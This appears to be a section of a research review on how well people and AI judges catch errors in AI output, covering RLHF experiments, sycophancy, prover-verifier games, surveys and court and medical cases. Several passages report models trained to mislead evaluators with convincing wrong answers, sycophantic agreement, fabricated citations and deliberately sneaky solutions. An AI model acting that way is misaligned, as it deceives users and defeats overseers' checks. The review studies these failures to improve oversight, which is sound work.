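The near-perfect hit rates in that study depended on the models always seeing a review that exposed the planted error. They don't show that these models would notice a false claim if nothing they saw contradicted it. The lay readers of chatbot answers let most subtle errors pass, while some AI overseers rejected most of the correct work, so people and AI overseers can fail in opposite ways.

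### Combining human and AI judgements

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining their separate judgements could work better than showing one to the other. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried this on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts from BrainBench, where the task is to pick the real abstract. In outline, their method estimates the probability that abstract A is the real one as

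P(A) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is one team member's confidence, positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B. Each weight w reflects how informative that member's past judgements were, and σ is the logistic function, as in the reward-model formula.

Adding a human to any team of Llama 2 models improved its accuracy, although the models were slightly better than the people. A human paired with a model also did better than two models. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding a human no longer reliably helped. The method therefore needs team members who are more confident when they are right, and who find different items difficult.

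The participants in that study were neuroscientists, so it does not show that non-experts would add anything. Yáñez and colleagues also left out the models that score highest on BrainBench, because a person may add little to a far stronger model.

Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the majority verdict of non-expert raters when it was not. The raters judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This gain of about 30 sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280, and accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

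This method can't correct errors the AI is confident about. The published figures imply that the fact-checker misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people reviewed. More than half of its mistakes therefore never reached a human rater.

Shi and colleagues had less success across their wider range of tasks. On 12.7% of all questions, their unaided committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always picking whichever answer was right would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall.

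It was hard to tell when to trust the human raters over the AI. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairs, even the best rule for each combination gave an accuracy that averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters was higher 64% of the time. These signals were too weak to pick out the human corrections without also replacing many correct AI answers. On 39 unsafe tasks for a household robot, the committee was right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, so a rule that favoured the more consistent source kept Sonnet's answer.

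On questions that the AI, Sonnet, got wrong, the combined verdict was right 7.2 points less often when raters had seen Sonnet's candidate answers than when they had worked alone.

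## Experiments that train models on imperfect human judgements

A false claim missed by a rater has wider effects than one missed by an ordinary reader, because the rater's approval becomes training data and the model learns to write more answers of that kind. Training removes the errors that raters catch and keeps the ones they miss, so the same raters catch a smaller and smaller share of the errors that remain.

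### How training selects missed errors

Suppose that of a model's 100 answers, 80 are correct, 10 contain a clumsy false claim and 10 contain a convincing one. An overseer catches 80% of the clumsy claims and 20% of the convincing ones, and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct answers. The developer trains the model until each kind of answer makes up the same share of its output as it did of the approved answers. If a kind of answer starts with share p and the overseer approves it with probability a, its share after n rounds of review and training is proportional to p × aⁿ.

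| Rounds of training | Correct | Clumsy errors | Convincing errors | Answers approved | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 74% | 50% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 10.8% | 78% | 32% |
| 2 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 11.0% | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 80% | 21% |

The model has become more accurate, and its approval rate has risen. But convincing errors now make up over 98% of its false answers, up from half, and the overseer catches only 21% of false answers, although the overseer's skill has not changed.

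The overseer approves convincing errors as often as correct answers, so those errors don't become rarer. If the overseer never rejected a correct answer, convincing errors would fall from 10% to 6% in three rounds. If the overseer approved 90% of convincing errors but still only 80% of correct answers, convincing errors would rise to 29% after ten rounds.

Real training adjusts a model's weights instead of copying approved answers, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. The example also assumes that a model rewarded for one kind of error will make the same kind of error on new questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this assumption in 814 training runs, which trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Automatic graders, including AI judges, supplied the reward.

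One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model was trained on this grader's judgements, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised the individual mistakes that were rewarded, whereas preferences about form generalised. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

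If human ratings work the same way, a rater who approves an invented finding about a protein will do little damage beyond that question, but a rater's tendency to favor long or assertive answers could affect everything the model writes.

A judge's false alarms can also affect a model's answers to questions outside its training data. One strict AI judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of those questions right, so it had not forgotten the answers. The model's overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the problem.

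### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model changes people's ability to catch its errors. One model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote computer programs.

The reward came from stand-ins for human judgement. For the stories, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because the study's evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

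In the human evaluation, 35 freelancers had three minutes per story question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups lacked time more than expertise. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
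|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators' approval rate for all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers' true accuracy hardly improved. In the first row's setting, evaluators' verdicts after the training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Evaluators spent about as long on each answer as before, so they were not putting in less effort.

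At first, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the code behind the story results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models were not given the stories, so their scores could not be based on whether an answer was right. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained lacked the information to answer the question.

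Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of reward. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the stories cut as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

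The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They stand by their claim, arguing that real raters don't have time to check long documents either and that many companies cut long texts to save computing power.

The human evaluation still shows that people approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. In the original story experiments, the model usually could not work out the answer and the reward model could not check its answers, so persuasion was the main way to earn a reward. When the model could earn a reward by being right, it became more accurate.

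The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also agree that the general risk is real, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in released products.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

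In RLHF, a convincing falsehood earns a reward only if raters prefer it to the alternative answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested such comparisons with 266 misconceptions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. For each misconception, the researchers paired an answer that convincingly agreed with it with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. To make each false answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

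The researchers then used the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false answer 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the model chose the false answer 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. These figures are closer to worst cases than to everyday rates because the researchers picked the most persuasive falsehoods they could generate.

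Crowd-workers without internet access also compared the false answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They also had the advantage of seeing a correction beside each false answer.

Sharma and colleagues also prompted a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge made the selection.

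More recent evidence suggests that raters have a weak general preference for answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to analyse three large collections of human choices between answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the rejected one.

| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
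|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The damage from training on human choices may therefore depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

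Raters may also have no firm reason for many of their choices. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the researchers secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. That does not prove the original choices were wrong. Random errors from carelessness would also mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, unlike errors that raters share.

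*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists preferring a fluent wrong answer as a common error in human judgements used as training data. It recommends fact-checking, expert labels and answers grounded in retrieved sources.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also reward a model for making its errors easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

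The researchers then trained two models against each other. In each round, a small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then earned rewards for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Unlike ordinary training on human approval, this method added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learned to catch errors it had missed.

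Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these as accurately as solutions from the original model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. However, the method achieved only about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

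The contractors could presumably do school mathematics, so the experiment tested checking under time pressure rather than checking without expertise. The method also needs known answers and a suitable verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and the solutions became hard to read when it had as much as the prover.

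The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them in later rounds. That result is less certain because it comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their scores.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite those solutions in a form that is easy to check. The second model has to keep the first one's answer even when that answer is wrong, so someone would still have to notice the error.

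### Human ratings, answer keys and AI judges

It is unclear how much the leading models of late 2026 still depend on non-expert ratings. Developers were already mixing sources of reward in 2023. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or tests can replace the rater. These catch a wrong result however convincing the argument for it, but a check on the final answer does not detect false statements in the explanation.

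Developers can use an AI judge when there is no answer key, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes training on a model's own verdicts as a central method. In Zhou's experiments, a small model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The inflated approval did not occur when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key.

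Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's reasoning. If a is the model's accuracy, and H and F are the judge's hit and false-alarm rates for whole answers, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a)(1 − H) − aF

The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, so it is at most 5 percentage points for a model that is right 95% of the time. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, training did not inflate approval at all. But even when the gap is small, overseers may be catching few of the false claims.

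When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself. Zhou proves that a judge who answers independently and accepts only matching answers approves wrong answers no more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. For non-experts, that limit may be very loose. On the GPQA science questions, skilled people from other fields were right only 34% of the time, so the limit would be about 66% if they did equally well on the questions the model got wrong.

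Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this kind of selection in twelve openly available versions of language models. The later stages of training teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before these stages and 56.7% after them. Naboulsi also built a reward model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It scored the output of the fully trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. But the models may simply have learned to supply citations when asked, and Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven".

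Training a model for honesty may not require raters or an answer key. Yue and Vance had a model answer each training question 32 times, and rewarded it for giving its most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where its answers had disagreed. On new questions, the trained model scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of one trained with the answer key, and it refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions on former-state capitals that it had known. Like asking a model the same question several times, the method can't expose a false claim that the model makes consistently.

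## Surveys and field records of people checking AI output

Participants in most of the experiments described so far knew they were there to judge something. In ordinary use, people first have to decide whether to check at all. Surveys record how often people say they check, while court files, journals and medical notes show some of the errors they did not catch.

### How many people check

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people chosen to match the US population. Seventy percent of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

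The researchers also asked whether people check the results, and if so, why and how. They received 890 usable answers, compared with 950 respondents who used generative AI. Of those who answered, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Only 13% said they always checked, though one of them wrote that they always check when unsure but might not if they know the subject well.

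People who checked often mentioned that they had seen mistakes before or that others would read the work. Those who didn't check said they trusted the AI, the task was unimportant or checking took too long. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers, a pattern the headline experiments would suggest.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two less reassuring studies. In one, a global study, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, fewer than a third of users checked regularly. These results can be consistent with the American survey, because someone who looks up one answer in five checks "sometimes" but also relies on unverified output and may not count as checking regularly. If that person picks the answers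 at random, they will miss about 80% of the errors even if every check works.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so these shares may not hold for the general public. A few people also contradicted themselves, saying that they verified everything but accepted AI-written summaries without question.

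### Checking what looks wrong

Some people check only when an answer seems odd. In the American survey, 11% of those who answered said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. One of the German-speaking respondents wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct."

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise false AI output. Slightly more than half of the 96 useful comments described judging the answer itself. The most common sign was an answer that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Students also distrusted answers that were too long or too general, agreed with everything the student said, or used "big words" to sound intelligent.

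Such cues can expose clumsy errors, but this kind of user checks an answer only after doubting it. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, lay readers doubted only half of the answers with subtle errors, so they would have missed the rest even if they had looked up every answer they doubted. Kelley and colleagues likewise warn that checking only suspicious output may miss the errors that are hardest to detect.

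People can't learn about this weakness from their own experience, because they know only about the errors they noticed. Suppose a user encounters 50 clumsy errors and 50 convincing ones, and notices 80% of the clumsy errors but only 10% of the convincing ones. The user will know about 40 clumsy errors and five convincing ones. Because almost 90% of the errors they know about were clumsy, they may conclude that they can rely on their sense of what looks wrong, even though they missed 55 of the 100 errors.

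Surveys about people's experience of AI errors can miss the errors people didn't notice. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of users said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Some of the 18% may have seen hallucinations and believed them. One of the unsure respondents said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to help detect errors, especially when people can't verify an answer, but their survey did not test whether people who trust their intuition detect more errors.

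The methods people use also vary in quality. In the American survey, a quarter of those who answered the question said they compared AI results with other sources, such as websites, reference works or experts. Among the students' comments about verification, 70% described an outside check, such as consulting lecture slides or running the code. The other 30% described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was. Repeating a question does not expose mistakes the model makes consistently, and asking for a source helps only if the student then opens it.

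### Checking the work of a coding agent

Surveys can't show whether people checked AI output well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. Studies in real settings were rare.

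In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without much thought. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or the AI had been doing well. Others realised only later that they had done it. One started paying attention again after discovering that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

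The researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's program contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they failed to fix one, they usually didn't suspect anything was wrong. In 79% of these cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

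Most participants tried to check the output. In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got in each half of the session.

| Stage reached | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
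|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In both rounds, participants did some extra checking in over 90% of attempts, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. A record that someone ran tests or asked questions is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight.

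Participants saw the results of their first three programs before starting the second round. In that round their checks were better targeted, and they fixed about half of the defects, up from 28%. The feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

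Knowledge of Python seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits the experiments in which specialists overlooked fewer errors in their own field.

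### False citations in court and at conferences

Some missed errors become public because someone else checks the output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and the reply was yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

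The lawyers who prepared and signed the brief should have checked it. They had the training, and looking up each decision in a legal database would have taken minutes. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have since punished lawyers for similar filings, treating the errors as the lawyers' professional failure to check rather than as excusable mistakes by a tool.

Invented court decisions are relatively easy to expose, because the other side has a reason to look them up and will find nothing. Detecting that a brief misdescribes a real decision takes more work, because someone has to read the decision and understand what the court held.

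A customer may have less reason than a lawyer to check AI output. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The customer could have found the error by reading another page on the same site, which had the correct information.

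Invented references have also got past peer reviewers. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 of them in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, spread across about 50 of the roughly 4,800 papers it examined. The authors should have caught them, and several reviewers had also read each paper.

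Searching for a title takes about a minute, but reviewers have little reason to do it for every reference. If each paper has 50 references and one paper in 96 contains an invented reference, a reviewer would have to spend about 80 hours looking up 4,800 references to find one affected paper. Most warnings from citation checkers are false for the same reason: errors are rare. Authors can check their references with far less work, because they should already have read the papers they cite.

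These cases don't show what share of AI errors people catch. Suppose 100 invented citations in court filings become public in a year. If lawyers removed another 9,900 before filing and no others went undetected, checking caught 99% of the 10,000 invented citations. If lawyers removed only 100 and another 9,800 remain undiscovered, checking caught 1%. The public record would look the same either way. A rising number of cases could mean that lawyers use AI more, that they check less, or that more people are looking for invented citations.

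### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg knew from the start that bixonimania was not real because she had invented it. Her team described the supposed condition, a darkening of the skin around the eyes caused by blue light, in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini also described it as real.

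The claim then reached a medical journal, *Cureus*, which in November 2024 published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and linked it to blue light. The sentence before it linked screen time to dark circles and the one after it discussed eye rubbing, so a reader who had never heard of bixonimania would have had little reason to question the claim.

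The authors should have checked the claim before it reached the journal's reviewers and editors, and they needed only to open the source to do so. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the name of the preprints' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The preprints also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up.

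Someone who read only the abstract would have had fewer clues. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the two preprints, uses ordinary scientific language to describe a randomised trial with 50 participants. A physicist might notice that it gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The title also mentions an "r-BS design".

*Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months after publishing it. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The paper's authors disagreed with the decision. According to the newsletter aicentral, an inquiry from *Nature* led to the retraction. (The newsletter wrongly says that peer reviewers cited the preprints; the paper's authors did.) The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

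Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the authors had not read the preprint. That is likely, but they could have found the reference through an ordinary search rather than from an AI system. The case is therefore better evidence that authors and reviewers can miss a false claim than that they failed to check a chatbot's answer.

The bixonimania case also shows how checking against other sources can fail. After November 2024, a chatbot user who looked up bixonimania could have found a paper in a peer-reviewed journal that appeared to confirm it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the paper also made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. She hopes reviewers stopped other papers from citing it, but says nobody can know whether they did.

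### Dictated medical notes

The strongest evidence that routine review can work comes from medical notes that doctors dictate to speech-recognition software. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *For the record* that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

These percentages match the results of a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes by Li Zhou and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. The software's drafts of 138 notes had at least one clinically significant error, as did the final signed versions of 17. Review removed such errors from about seven in eight of the affected notes. The researchers compared each version with the original recording, so they also counted errors that nobody had caught at the time.

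But most of the improvement came from professional transcriptionists, who corrected the drafts first and reduced errors of all kinds from 7.4 to 0.4 per 100 words. After the doctors had reviewed and signed the notes, the rate was 0.3. The transcriptionists were trained staff whose job was to correct text, and they had a recording to compare it with, while a person who glances over a chatbot's answer has neither advantage.

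Speech recognition also tends to make different errors than a language model does. It often replaces a word with one that sounds similar, which can leave a sentence that makes no sense. But some of its mistakes read smoothly. O'Kane and colleagues mention an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system transcribed as at least ten minutes. A patient might miss this error, though an orthodontist would probably notice it.

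Newer systems record a whole consultation and use a language model to summarise it. O'Kane and colleagues give reported rates of 1.47% for note sentences containing invented information and 3.45% for transcript sentences whose relevant content the notes omit. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A doctor can check an invented statement against their memory of the conversation, but omissions may be harder to notice because nothing in the note prompts the doctor to recall what is missing.
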